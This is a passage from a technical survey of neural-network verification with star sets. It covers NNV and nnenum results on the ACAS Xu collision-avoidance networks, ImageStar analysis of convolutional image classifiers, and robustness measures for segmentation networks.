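On a graph of the neuron's output against its input, these inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. Bounding a ReLU this way is called the triangle relaxation. For N neurons, it adds at most N variables and 3N inequalities to the star. For an ACAS Xu network, that means at most 300 variables and 900 inequalities, whereas exact analysis could in principle produce 2³⁰⁰ stars.

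In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons. If α₃ and α₄ stand for their outputs, the upper bounds are

α₃ ≤ (α₁ + α₂ + 2)/2, α₄ ≤ (α₁ − α₂ + 2)/2.

When the last layer adds the outputs, α₂ cancels, which leaves y ≤ α₁ + 2 ≤ 3. Both outputs are at least 0, and they can be 0 together, so the approximate range is 0 to 3. One point in the star has α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0 and α₃ = α₄ = 1.5, which gives y = 3, but the network outputs 2 for the input (1, 0). Since the star contains points that don't match the network's output, approximate analysis can't produce a complete set of counterexamples, or even prove that one exists.

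Tran and colleagues compared this analysis with two methods from other researchers, DeepZ and DeepPoly. DeepZ uses zonotopes. It encloses the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram, which in this example puts each neuron's output between x/2 and x/2 + 1. Adding the two outputs gives a range for y from a₁ to a₁ + 2, or −1 to 3 over all inputs. The lower limit is negative even though a sum of ReLU outputs never is. Simple interval arithmetic gives a higher upper limit, 4, because it bounds each neuron separately between 0 and 2, so α₂ doesn't cancel.

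| Method | Range of y | Proves y ≤ 2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact stars | 0 to 2 | Yes |
| Approximate star | 0 to 3 | No |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | No |
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | No |

DeepPoly also uses a triangle, but it keeps only one lower bound per neuron, such as β ≥ 0, to limit computation. In the example, this bound gives the same range as the approximate star. The missing inequality β ≥ xᵢ matters when a later layer subtracts a neuron's output. If a neuron's input is 2, the star fixes its output at 2, while DeepPoly's triangle allows any value from 0 to 2. The star's triangle in the example has an area of 2, and DeepPoly's triangle and DeepZ's parallelogram each have an area of 4.

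### The 2019 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested 17 pairs of a network and a property, and all were safe. Eleven pairs used the slower-intruder property and five used the oncoming-intruder property. The last used a property that requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay below a fixed limit when the intruder is distant and slow.

The main competing program was Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues had introduced two years earlier. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programming, to handle ReLUs. Reluplex treats a neuron's input and output as separate variables, lets them temporarily violate the ReLU function, and repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only after repairing it five times. This made it a strong baseline in 2017. With a limit of four hours per query, Reluplex solved all eight simple queries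 about two ACAS Xu networks, taking at most 93 seconds on each, while the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three.

The 2019 tests ran on an Amazon cloud machine with 96 cores and 384 GB of memory. Exact analysis with stars and an older version that stored its sets as polytopes each used 90 cores. The approximate methods used one core each, and Reluplex can only use one. The time limit was 24 hours for Reluplex and one hour for the polytope method.

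| Method | Cores | Proved, out of 17 | Time per instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 1 | 17 | 42 to 5,986 s |
| Exact, polytopes | 90 | 10 | 233 to 2,759 s when it finished |
| Exact, stars | 90 | 17 | 6.3 to 1,481 s |
| Approximate star | 1 | 14 | 5.5 to 13.8 s |
| DeepPoly, as rewritten in NNV | 1 | 6 | 5.3 to 6.4 s |
| DeepZ, as rewritten in NNV | 1 | 5 | 0.05 to 0.10 s |

Tran and colleagues reported that exact star analysis was about 19 times faster than Reluplex on average. This figure is the mean of 17 ratios, which range from 4 to 62. In total, Reluplex took about 15,200 seconds and exact star analysis about 1,970, a ratio of less than 8. This ratio is lower mainly because exact analysis took longer on the distant-intruder instance than on the other 16 combined.

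The unequal hardware weakens this comparison much more than the choice of average does. Tran and colleagues measured one slower-intruder instance with different numbers of cores. On a single core, exact analysis took 790 seconds, while Reluplex took 653. Exact analysis took 80 seconds with ten cores and 31 seconds with 90. The ability to use many cores is an advantage for anyone who has them, but on this instance the whole speed-up came from the extra cores. The experiments do not show that the exact star algorithm needed less computation than Reluplex.

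The comparison with polytopes is better evidence for star sets, because both methods used 90 cores and split at neurons in the same way. Star sets were 36 to 80 times faster on the ten instances that the polytope method finished within an hour. The polytope method ran out of time on the other seven.

Approximate star analysis was on average 118 times faster than Reluplex. Each ran on one core, so the hardware comparison was roughly fair, but the tasks were not quite the same. Reluplex can also establish that a property is violated, which approximate analysis cannot do alone. The average also includes three instances for which approximate analysis returned "unknown", and it falls to about 105 without them.

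The approximate star method proved 14 of the 17 instances, while DeepPoly proved six and DeepZ five. The running times are less informative, because Tran and colleagues rewrote the other two methods in MATLAB to plot the reachable sets. DeepZ was by far the fastest, since zonotopes are quicker to bound than stars.

Computing the reachable set took about 95% of the star-based methods' running time, and checking it against the unsafe region took the rest. Once NNV has computed the set, it can therefore check further properties of the same inputs in little extra time. Reluplex would have to start again for each property.

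Tran and colleagues also tested five networks that recognise handwritten digits. Using an image of the digit 1, they looked for the largest per-pixel change δ at which each method could still prove that the network's answer stayed the same.

| Hidden layers | Neurons | DeepZ | DeepPoly | Approximate star | Exact stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 | 0.0046 | 0.0046 | 0.0048 | At least 0.0058 |
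| 5 | 250 | 0.0087 | 0.0095 | 0.0101 | Timed out |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.0072 | 0.0084 | 0.0089 | Timed out |
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | 0.0027 | Timed out |
| 1 | 4,000 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | 0.0034 | Timed out |

The star method did best of the approximate methods on the three deeper networks, but the margins were small, and the test used a single image, which is weak evidence about a method. For networks with one hidden layer, any difference was too small to detect at the search's tolerance of 0.0001. Exact analysis ran out of memory on the smallest network for changes above 0.0058 and reached the one-hour limit on the other four. These networks have 784 inputs, compared with five for ACAS Xu, so a small change to every pixel can produce a very large number of activation patterns.

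### Later tests on the same networks

In their 2020 paper on NNV, Tran and colleagues compared the methods again on a desktop computer, giving each program four cores. They tested the oncoming-intruder and slower-intruder properties on all 45 networks. Each property holds for 42 networks and fails for three.

The three failures may not be faults. Katz and colleagues had proved both properties for 42 networks and deliberately left out three, so the failures must be in those three. These networks are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will not be lost for at least 60 seconds. Flying straight on may be reasonable in those cases.

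| Program | Oncoming intruder, total time | Slower intruder, total time |
|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | 28,454 s | 11,880 s |
| Marabou, the successor to Reluplex | 19,466 s | 8,470 s |
| NNV, exact stars | 1,371 s | 470 s |
| ReluVal | 416 s | 27 s |
| NNV, approximate star | 52 s (29 networks proved) | 19 s (32 networks proved) |

Exact star analysis was 21 times faster than Reluplex on the oncoming-intruder property and 25 times faster on the slower-intruder property. It was still five or six times faster after dividing by four to allow for the number of cores. This is much better evidence than the 2019 figure, although it applies to an improved version of the algorithm. The improved version solves fewer linear programs because it first quickly estimates each neuron's range from the ranges of the predicate variables.

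ReluVal was faster than exact star analysis on both properties, by a factor of 3 on one and 17 on the other. It computes bounds with symbolic intervals and repeatedly divides the input region into smaller pieces, which works well when a network has only five inputs. The approximate star method remained more precise than DeepPoly's method and zonotopes. DeepPoly's method proved the oncoming-intruder property for ten networks and the slower-intruder property for none, while zonotopes proved them for two and one, respectively.

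Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) report more recent figures in *NNV3*, a paper on the latest version of the tool. They tested 20 instances of each property, with a limit of 900 seconds per instance, on a computer with a 24-core Intel i9 processor, 64 GB of memory and an Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card.

| Property | Analysis | Proved | Violated | Unknown | Timed out | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
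| Oncoming intruder | Exact | 8 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 58.2 s |
| Oncoming intruder | Approximate | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0.69 s |
| Slower intruder | Exact | 9 | 3 | 0 | 8 | 84.0 s |
| Slower intruder | Approximate | 9 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0.90 s |

The mean times for exact analysis evidently exclude the instances that timed out, because nine runs of 900 seconds alone would bring the average over 20 instances to 405 seconds. With the 15-minute limit, approximate analysis was faster than exact analysis and settled slightly more of the 40 instances, 25 compared with 23.

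The timeouts are surprising because in 2020 exact analysis settled all 90 cases in about half an hour in total on an older four-core desktop. Tumlin and colleagues do not explain the difference. It may come from changes in the software, its settings or the number of cores used, so the 2026 times are not a good measure of what exact star analysis can do.

Tumlin and colleagues also tested MathWorks' AI Verification Library, a commercial alternative for MATLAB users. For properties of this type, the library offered only interval bounds. It found four counterexamples but proved none of the 40 instances, which fits the loose interval result in the small example.

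The ACAS Xu networks are no longer difficult for the best verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that α,β-CROWN settled all 186 of the competition's ACAS Xu instances, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The program computes bounds on a graphics card and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. After 2019, Bak also made exact star analysis much faster, sometimes by a factor of hundreds, by redesigning it for nnenum.

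## nnenum: making exact analysis fast

NNV's exact algorithm moves a growing collection of stars through a network one layer at a time. For nnenum, Bak and colleagues kept the star sets and the splitting rule but turned the procedure into a search. They then measured a series of improvements, none of which adds error. When a property holds, nnenum still has to examine the same activation patterns as NNV, so it can only be faster by doing less computation per pattern or using more processor cores.

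The main tests covered four of the original ten ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks, with a limit of ten minutes for each of the 180 instances. They ran on a laptop with a six-core Xeon processor. Properties 1 and 2 concern an intruder that is far away and much slower. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay at or below 1,500. Property 2 requires that this score never be the highest of the five, which would make "clear of conflict" the least preferred advisory. Properties 3 and 4 are the oncoming-intruder and slower-intruder properties. The four properties hold in 135 instances and fail in 45, and 39 of the failures are violations of property 2.

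### Verification as a tree search

The possible activation patterns form a tree, with the star of all inputs at its root. nnenum advances a star through the network one neuron at a time, and the tree branches only where an unstable neuron splits the star. Each leaf is a star that has passed through the whole network under one activation pattern.

The program keeps a waiting list of unfinished stars, along with the layer and neuron each has reached. It repeatedly takes a star from the list, advances it by one neuron and puts the result back, or both results if the star splits. When a star reaches the output, the program checks whether it overlaps the unsafe set. An overlap gives a counterexample and ends the search. If the list empties without an overlap, the property holds. Every new entry is further along than the one it came from, so the search always ends.

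The small network from the ACAS Xu case has h₁ = max(0, a₁ + a₂), h₂ = max(0, a₁ − a₂) and y = h₁ + h₂. Its tree has four leaves because the first split produces one star with h₁ active and another with h₁ inactive, and each splits again at h₂.

NNV's layer-by-layer order is close to breadth-first search, which advances the star that has made the least progress, while depth-first search advances the one that has made the most. The first version of nnenum settled 90 of the 180 instances with breadth-first search and 124 with depth-first search. The 34 additional instances were all violations of property 2. Depth-first search gets a star to the output quickly and can stop if it finds a violation, while breadth-first search has to carry every star through nearly the whole network first.

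A proof of safety has to cover every path, so the search order hardly affects the time for safe instances. For the oncoming-intruder property on network 1-1 (used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have no time left before losing vertical separation), depth-first search reduced the time only from 561 to 526 seconds. Depth-first search also saves memory on both safe and unsafe instances. It stores at most one waiting star for each split on the current path, or 300 for an ACAS Xu network, while breadth-first search may have to store hundreds of thousands.

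### Fewer linear programs

In a talk about the work, *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, Bak (2020) described repeatedly finding and removing the program's bottleneck. At first the program spent most of its time making unnecessary copies. To find the possible signs of a neuron's input xᵢ, it copied the star twice, added xᵢ ≤ 0 to one copy and xᵢ ≥ 0 to the other, and used a linear-programming solver to check whether each still contained any points. Computing the lowest and highest values of xᵢ instead, as the 2019 algorithm did, avoids the copies. This change more than halved the time on the instance above, to 232 seconds.

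Solving linear programs then became the bottleneck. Only the possible signs of xᵢ matter, so nnenum can often compute just one bound. Bak and colleagues attached a concrete point to each star and moved it through the network with the star. If xᵢ = 0.3 at that point, then xᵢ can be positive, and one linear program for the lower bound determines whether it can also be negative. If it can, the star splits, with the original point in one half and the solver's solution in the other. This halved the time again, to 116 seconds.

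A zonotope can sometimes reduce the number of linear programs to zero. nnenum stores a box around the values that the star's predicate variables can take, lⱼ ≤ αⱼ ≤ uⱼ. With the star's own centre c and basis matrix V, this box defines a zonotope that contains the star. The lowest value of xᵢ over the zonotope is

cᵢ + Σⱼ min(Vᵢⱼ lⱼ, Vᵢⱼ uⱼ),

and the highest value is the same sum with max in place of min. If these two values have the same sign, so does xᵢ throughout the star. If they don't, the program falls back on linear programming. This use of a cheap outer set to avoid exact computation is called a zonotope pre-filter.

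By itself, the pre-filter had mixed results. The time for the oncoming-intruder instance fell from 116 to 80 seconds, but the time for property 2 on the same network rose slightly, from 159 to 165 seconds, and the number of instances settled stayed at 147. Each split adds an inequality to the star but leaves the zonotope unchanged. After many splits, the zonotope can be so much larger than the star that its range for nearly every neuron includes zero.

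### Shrinking the zonotope after a split

A zonotope cannot represent a half-space cut exactly, but the box around the predicate variables can shrink. Suppose that α₁ and α₂ each lie between −1 and 1 and a split adds α₁ + α₂ ≥ 1. Since α₂ is at most 1, α₁ must be at least 0, and the same argument applies to α₂. The box therefore shrinks to a quarter of its area. In general, after a split adds f·α ≤ g, each αᵢ with a positive coefficient fᵢ must satisfy

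αᵢ ≤ (g − Σ_{j≠i} min(fⱼ lⱼ, fⱼ uⱼ)) / fᵢ,

and a negative coefficient gives a lower bound in the same way. No linear program is necessary.

This calculation considers only the newest inequality. In the small network, when both neurons are active, α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0 and α₁ − α₂ ≥ 0. Neither inequality shrinks the box by itself, but together they imply α₁ ≥ 0. Linear programming would find this tighter bound, which requires solving two linear programs per predicate variable, or ten for an ACAS Xu network. Bak and colleagues tried both methods, and the simple one solved more instances. For the oncoming-intruder property on network 1-1, the linear programs took more time than they saved.

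They also changed when the program computes the signs. If a neuron is stable in a star, it is stable in every part of that star, so checking the whole layer before the first split can avoid repeating the check in many branches. But an unstable neuron needs another check after each split. On balance, the earlier checks helped a little.

The last change was to use all the processor's cores. Each thread works through its own waiting list, and when one runs out of work, the others pass it some of theirs through a shared queue. Bak and colleagues tested this on property 2 for network 4-2, which has 484,555 paths. In an earlier evaluation, every program ran for more than 55 minutes or ran out of memory on this instance. nnenum took 655 seconds with one thread on the laptop and about 15 seconds on a rented machine with 48 cores. Doubling the number of cores roughly halved the time, up to the number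 of physical cores.

The table shows the cumulative effect of the changes, except that the two ways to shrink the box are alternatives. Times are in seconds.

| Version of nnenum | Settled, out of 180 | Property 2, network 1-1 | Oncoming intruder, network 1-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 90 | Timed out | 561 |
| Depth-first search | 124 | Timed out | 526 |
| Lowest and highest values, no copies | 131 | 404 | 232 |
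| Concrete point | 147 | 159 | 116 |
| Zonotope pre-filter | 147 | 165 | 80 |
| Signs for the whole layer first | 152 | 128 | 58 |
| Box shrunk by linear programming | 157 | 67 | 103 |
| Box shrunk by the simple formula | 166 | 46 | 58 |
| Simple formula, 12 threads | 180 | 10 | 12 |

NNV also adopted the pre-filter. The quick range estimates that Tran and colleagues described in 2020 already amounted to bounding a zonotope. A 2021 version explicitly gave each star an outer zonotope. *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025) reports that this version was faster than both the earlier star method and Reluplex, but notes that the star method had already outperformed Reluplex without the outer zonotope. The comparison with Reluplex therefore can't show how much the pre-filter contributed.

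### Comparison with other verifiers

With 12 threads, nnenum was the only program in the comparison to settle all 180 instances within ten minutes each. The slowest, property 1 on network 4-6, took 408 seconds. The other programs were Marabou (also with 12 parallel workers), the exact analysis in NNV, and Neurify (a faster successor to ReluVal).

| Program | Property 1 | Property 2 | Oncoming intruder | Slower intruder | Total |
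|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 180 |
| Neurify | 45 | 38 | 45 | 45 | 173 |
| Marabou | 15 | 24 | 32 | 41 | 112 |
| NNV, exact | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 90 |

The programs never contradicted each other, which is some evidence that the implementations are correct.

Neurify settled fewer instances but was usually faster when it finished. On property 1 it took about 280 seconds in total, while nnenum took about 4,700. Property 1 limits the "clear of conflict" score to 1,500, which is extremely generous. On network 1-1, for example, the score never reaches 1. A very loose bound is enough to prove the property, but exact analysis still visits every path. Bak and colleagues also found the limit odd, since only the relative scores determine the advisory. Without property 1, nnenum was generally faster on instances that took more than about two seconds. Bak and colleagues chose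 this subset after seeing the results, so the comparison is better evidence of where exact analysis does well than of which program is faster overall.

The remaining six ACAS Xu properties each apply to one network, and property 6 covers two separate input regions. The times below are again in seconds, and a dash means the program gave no result.

| Property | Result | nnenum | Neurify | NNV, exact | Marabou |
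|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Safe | 13 | 12 | 671 | 1,969 |
| 6, first region | Safe | 67 | 3 | 6,230 | 12,425 |
| 6, second region | Safe | 76 | 1 | 7,612 | 17,755 |
| 7 | Violated | 5,948 | 804 | – | – |
| 8 | Violated | 0.7 | 64 | – | – |
| 9 | Safe | 88 | 393 | 12,576 | 15,235 |
| 10 | Safe | 12 | 1 | 457 | 2,795 |

Katz and colleagues had found a network that violates property 8 by contradicting its lookup table. Depth-first search reached a violation almost at once. Property 7 covers the entire input space, and nnenum explored hundreds of millions of paths before it found a violation.

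Property 9 allowed a comparison with ERAN, a verifier from ETH Zurich that combines zonotopes with an exact optimisation method. ERAN took 318 seconds, using a built-in strategy that first divides the inputs into 6,300 regions. That time excludes the time someone spent finding the number of regions to use. NNV and nnenum both explored 338,600 paths, but nnenum was about 140 times faster. Judged by NNV's time alone, exact enumeration would have seemed far slower than over-approximation on this problem.

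For network 1-1, the improvements other than parallelism made nnenum about ten times faster, and 12 threads made it about five times faster again. Using Python instead of MATLAB does not seem to explain the speed-up over NNV. On the oncoming-intruder property, nnenum's breadth-first version took 561 seconds for network 1-1, compared with 564 for NNV, and it was much slower than NNV for network 1-2.

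### Coarse sets first, splitting last

Exact analysis does unnecessary work when the unsafe set is far from anything the network can output. Approximate analysis avoids this work but is often inconclusive. NNV's approximate star method proved only 68 of the 180 instances, and exact nnenum was nearly as fast on those, with the largest difference being 3.1 seconds for nnenum and 1.2 for NNV. In his talk, Bak therefore proposed combining the two approaches. The difficulty is deciding when to split and when to over-approximate.

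The later version of nnenum first tries to prove the property with a coarse set and uses a more precise one only if the proof fails. According to Bak's project page, *nnenum*, the program uses three kinds of zonotope and stars with the triangle relaxation. If none of these proves the property, it splits the star at an unstable neuron and tries again on each half. Link reports that it splits at the first neuron it had over-approximated.

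The small network shows how this works for the property y ≤ 2.5. The zonotope and the approximate star both bound y by 3 over all inputs, so neither proves the property, and the program splits at h₁. If h₁ is inactive, y equals h₂, and a zonotope is enough to show that it is at most 2. This half needs no further splits. If h₁ is active, then y = α₁ + α₂ + h₂, and the triangle's upper bound on h₂ gives

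y ≤ α₁ + α₂ + (α₁ − α₂ + 2)/2 = 1 + 1.5α₁ + 0.5α₂ ≤ 3.

The program has to split again, at h₂.

| Part of the input set | Upper bound on y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 3 | Split at h₁ |
| h₁ inactive | 2 | Proved |
| h₁ active | 3 | Split at h₂ |
| h₁ and h₂ active | 2 | Proved |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | 2 | Proved |

The search ends with three leaves instead of four. For a network this small, the two failed attempts probably take more computation than the fourth leaf would have. In a larger network, though, one successful proof near the root could remove up to about a million paths if 20 unstable neurons remained below that point.

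The combined method remains complete because splitting gradually replaces over-approximation with exact analysis. Everything before the first over-approximated neuron is exact, and splitting on that neuron makes each half exact up to and including it. A network with N neurons therefore allows at most N splits on any path, after which no over-approximation is left and the result matches exact enumeration. Bak described this approach in a 2020 paper on execution-guided over-approximation, which *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists among its references.

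However, the simple version of this idea can be slower than exact analysis. According to *nnenum* (2021), applying it directly reduces performance because over-approximation errors cascade. When the program bounds one neuron loosely, it overestimates the ranges in the next layer. More neurons then appear unstable, and each adds another triangle and more error. Most attempts near the root of the tree may fail, in which case the program does the over-approximate analysis and still has to split. Splitting at the first over-approximated neuron addresses the error where the cascade begins.

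Link developed an alternative that chooses where to split by examining a false counterexample, a point in the over-approximate set that violates the property but doesn't correspond to any actual output. In the example, one such point has α₁ = α₂ = 1, h₁ = 2, h₂ = 1 and y = 3. For this input, the network does give h₁ = 2, but h₂ is actually 0. Link's method would therefore make h₂ exact first, while nnenum starts with h₁. A better choice of neuron can avoid splits, but finding it requires additional checks with a solver.

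The later version of nnenum took part in the first VNN-COMP, in 2020. According to Bak, it was the only program to verify all the ACAS Xu benchmarks, and each took less than ten seconds. There were 186 benchmarks, which matches the earlier 180 instances plus one for each of properties 5 to 10. The slowest of these had taken the exact version more than an hour and a half. Over-approximation may not account for all of the improvement, because nnenum can also run several published attacks, which search for inputs that violate a property. An attack may quickly find a violation if one exists, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the property holds.

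### Limits of the method

nnenum handles only networks that it can treat as combinations of affine maps and ReLUs. This includes max pooling, a layer that outputs the largest of several values, because max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). It excludes smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, which no finite number of splits can turn into linear pieces.

As with HyLAA, a "safe" result depends on ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Bak and colleagues did not account for rounding errors in the linear programs because they knew of no fast solver that rounded its answers outward to cover them. Reluplex, Marabou, ERAN and NNV have the same weakness.

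Linear programming still takes much of nnenum's running time and runs on a CPU. The 2020 version used GLPK, a free solver that is probably slower than the commercial Gurobi. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) lists Gurobi as a new option, along with a kind of bound that is similar to DeepPoly's and takes less computation. nnenum remains in use, and Ladner and colleagues list it as a participant in 12 of the 2026 competition's benchmarks.

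Bak and colleagues acknowledged that they might have fitted their improvements too closely to ACAS Xu, since they tested on little else. Their measurements already took more than five days. They argued that the ACAS Xu networks resemble others used for control in size and number of inputs. Networks that process images are quite different. Shrinking the box takes ten linear programs for a network with five inputs, but 1,568 for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit. More importantly, the number of paths quickly becomes too large. Exact nnenum succeeded on some image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs, but only when the changes to the image were small enough. Bak and colleagues concluded that enumerating paths was the wrong approach for image networks.

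## Image classifiers and segmentation networks

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, while a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Networks that process photographs usually have convolutional layers, which detect the same small patterns all over an image. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) adapted exact and approximate star-set analysis to these networks.

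### Stars made of images

A convolutional layer slides a filter, a small grid of weights, across an image. At each position it multiplies every pixel under the filter by the matching weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. This is an affine map, so an ordinary star set could represent the result exactly. But the matrix for a layer that turns a 224 × 224 colour photograph into 64 filtered images of the same size would have about 480 billion entries, nearly all of them zero.

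An ImageStar avoids this matrix. It is still a triple ⟨c, V, P⟩, but its centre and basis vectors keep the shape of images, with a height, a width and a number of channels (three for a colour photograph). To pass an ImageStar through a convolutional layer, NNV applies the convolution to the centre with the bias and to each basis image without it, and leaves the predicate unchanged.

For example, suppose a 2 × 2 patch has 0 and 4 + α in its top row and 2 and 3 in its bottom row, with α between −2 and 2. Its basis image has a 1 at the top right and zeros elsewhere. Suppose the filter has weights 1 and 1 in its top row, −1 and 0 in its bottom row, and a bias of −1. It gives 0 + 4 − 2 + 0 − 1 = 1 for the centre and, without the bias, 1 for the basis image, so the output is 1 + α.

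Average pooling, which shrinks an image by replacing each patch with its mean, is also affine and turns this patch into 2.25 + 0.25α. Batch normalisation applies

y = γ(x − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

to each channel. After training, every symbol on the right except x is a fixed number, so the layer only rescales and shifts its input. ImageStars pass through all of these layers without error, and through fully connected layers as well.

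### Why max pooling is harder

Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each patch. In the example, that value is 4 + α when α ≥ −1 and 3 when α ≤ −1. Exact analysis therefore splits the ImageStar in two, adding one of these inequalities to each half. Up to four values in a 2 × 2 patch could be the largest, so a layer with ten output pixels could turn one ImageStar into as many as 4¹⁰, or about a million.

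Approximate analysis introduces a new predicate variable β for the largest value, with three inequalities:

β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3, β ≤ 6.

The last bound uses the highest value that any pixel in the patch can reach. It is loose, because at α = −2 the maximum is exactly 3 but β can be anything from 3 to 6. With nnenum's approach, the maximum can be written as 3 + max(0, 1 + α). Applying the triangle relaxation to this ReLU gives β ≤ 4.5 + 0.75α, which reduces the permitted area on a graph of β against α from 7.5 to 1.5. For a patch with three or four candidates, however, this rewriting needs several ReLUs and can add more predicate variables.

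NNV must also determine which pixels could be the largest. Tran and colleagues estimate that computing the exact range of every pixel in a 224 × 224 ImageStar with 32 channels would take about ten hours, at 0.01 seconds per linear program. NNV therefore first uses its quick range estimates to discard pixels that cannot be the largest, then solves linear programs only for the rest.

### Handwritten digits

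Tran and colleagues trained a small, a medium and a large convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 images of handwritten digits. They attacked 100 correctly classified images by darkening the brightest pixels. Any pixel with a value of at least d, on a scale from 0 to 255, could take any value between 0 and δ times its old one. With δ = 0.01, a pixel at 255 could take any value between 0 and 2.55.

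The attack changed an average of 15 of the 784 pixels at d = 250 and 25 at d = 240. Each of these pixels varied by less than four grey levels, even at the largest δ. A proof therefore covers images in which the brightest pixels are almost black, but not images in which they keep half their original brightness.

The table compares approximate ImageStars with NNV's own version of DeepPoly's method. The times appear to be totals for all 100 images, since the small network took only 0.74 seconds on one image with a larger δ.

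| Network | Attack | DeepPoly, proved | ImageStar, proved | DeepPoly, time | ImageStar, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | d = 250, δ = 0.005 | 86 | 87 | 11 s | 16 s |
| Small | d = 240, δ = 0.015 | 65 | 71 | 54 s | 119 s |
| Medium | d = 250, δ = 0.005 | 86 | 99 | 214 s | 52 s |
| Medium | d = 240, δ = 0.015 | 38 | 88 | 3,148 s | 2,462 s |
| Large | d = 250, δ = 0.005 | 90 | 99 | 917 s | 67 s |
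| Large | d = 240, δ = 0.015 | Out of memory | 99 | – | 1,523 s |

ImageStars proved more images in every setting, and the advantage was greatest on the medium and large networks.

NNV's version of DeepZ, the zonotope method, did not prove any image robust, and it took 93 seconds on one that ImageStars settled in 0.74. This is probably weak evidence about zonotopes in general. Tran and colleagues also ran ERAN's original DeepZ on a network for small colour photographs, using the 48 of 100 test images that the network classified correctly. Under the strongest attack, ERAN proved 44 of the 48 robust in 129 seconds, while NNV proved 46 in 468 seconds. Under the weakest attack, both proved all 48, and NNV was faster.

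### VGG16 and VGG19

VGG16 and VGG19 are much larger classifiers, which sort photographs into 1,000 categories. VGG16 has about 138 million parameters. Tran and colleagues took 20 photographs of bell peppers and used DeepFool, a program that searches for a small change that makes a classifier answer wrongly, to produce a misclassified version of each. The images they verified lay on the straight line between the original and the misclassified version:

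image = original + (l + δ)(misclassified − original), 0 ≤ δ ≤ δ_max.

Here l is the fraction of the attack already applied, and only δ varies. With l = 0.97 and δ_max = 10⁻⁷, the input set begins 97% of the way to the misclassified image and covers the next ten-millionth of the line.

| Fraction of attack, l | VGG16, proved out of 20 | VGG19, proved out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 17 | 20 |
| 0.97 | 17 | 20 |
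| 0.98 | 17 | 19 |

These results were the same for δ_max = 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁷. DeepPoly's method verified the same number of images as ImageStars in every setting, so the VGG tests do not show that ImageStars are more precise. ImageStars took between 314 and 339 seconds per setting on a desktop computer. DeepPoly's method took about as long in ten of the 12 settings, but took 469 and 885 seconds in the other two.

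For one of the photographs, Tran and colleagues also compared exact and approximate analysis. Both methods proved every VGG16 instance in about a minute. On VGG19, the two methods gave the same results up to 97% of the attack. At 98%, exact analysis found images that the network classified as strawberries, while approximate analysis returned "unknown".

### Large networks and tiny input sets

The computation needed for the analysis depends more on how many ReLUs and max-pooling patches can change their behaviour within the input set than on the number of parameters. VGG's first layer has 3.2 million ReLUs, but when the input set is a very short line segment, almost all of their inputs stay on the same side of zero. If none crossed zero and the same pixel stayed largest in every patch, the whole network would act as one affine map, and the analysis would take little more computation than running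 the network on two images.

Small increases in the size of the input set can make exact analysis much slower. On VGG19, at 50% of the attack, doubling δ_max from 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ increased the time from 234 to 1,770 seconds. Approximate analysis avoids the splits but adds a basis image for each unstable neuron. With 100 unstable neurons in the first layer, the ImageStar passed to the next layer would take up about 2.4 GB. If every number in the photograph could vary independently, the ImageStar would take up almost 4 TB after the first convolution, before any ReLU added to it.

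The verified sets are also extremely small. Even if DeepFool had changed a pixel by 100 grey levels, that pixel would vary by only 0.00001 of a level across the shorter segment, which is less than the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers around 200. An ordinary image file stores whole grey levels, so it could not record the difference between any two images in the set. Covering the full line from one original to its misclassified version would take ten million such segments, or about 19 years at a minute each, and would still cover only one direction out of 150,528.

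The experiments show that NNV can process a network of this size, but they are very weak evidence that VGG is robust. Tran and colleagues acknowledged that every method they knew of, including their own, could handle large networks only for small input sets.

### Labelling every pixel

A semantic segmentation network assigns a label such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel, instead of one label to the whole image. In an example from VeriVITAL's *Semantic Segmentation*, the network computes 180,224 scores for a 128 × 128 image with 11 possible labels. A single yes-or-no answer about robustness would not be very useful, because it may not matter if one pixel at the edge of an object changes label.

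*Robustness Verification of Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks Using Relaxed Reachability* (Tran, Pal and colleagues, 2021) extended NNV to semantic segmentation networks and introduced measures based on pixel counts. For each pixel, the analysis finds every label that could have the highest score. The pixel is robust if the correct label is the only candidate, and non-robust if the correct label is not a candidate. If the candidates include both the correct label and others, approximate analysis leaves the pixel's status unknown.

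Pal, Lee and Johnson, in *Benchmark*, define three measures on this basis:

- The robustness value is the percentage of all pixels that are robust.
- The robustness sensitivity is the number of non-robust and unknown pixels divided by the number of attacked pixels.
- The robust IoU (intersection over union) compares the verified labels with the correct ones. For each label, it divides the number of pixels that have the label in both images by the number that have it in either, then averages the results over all labels.

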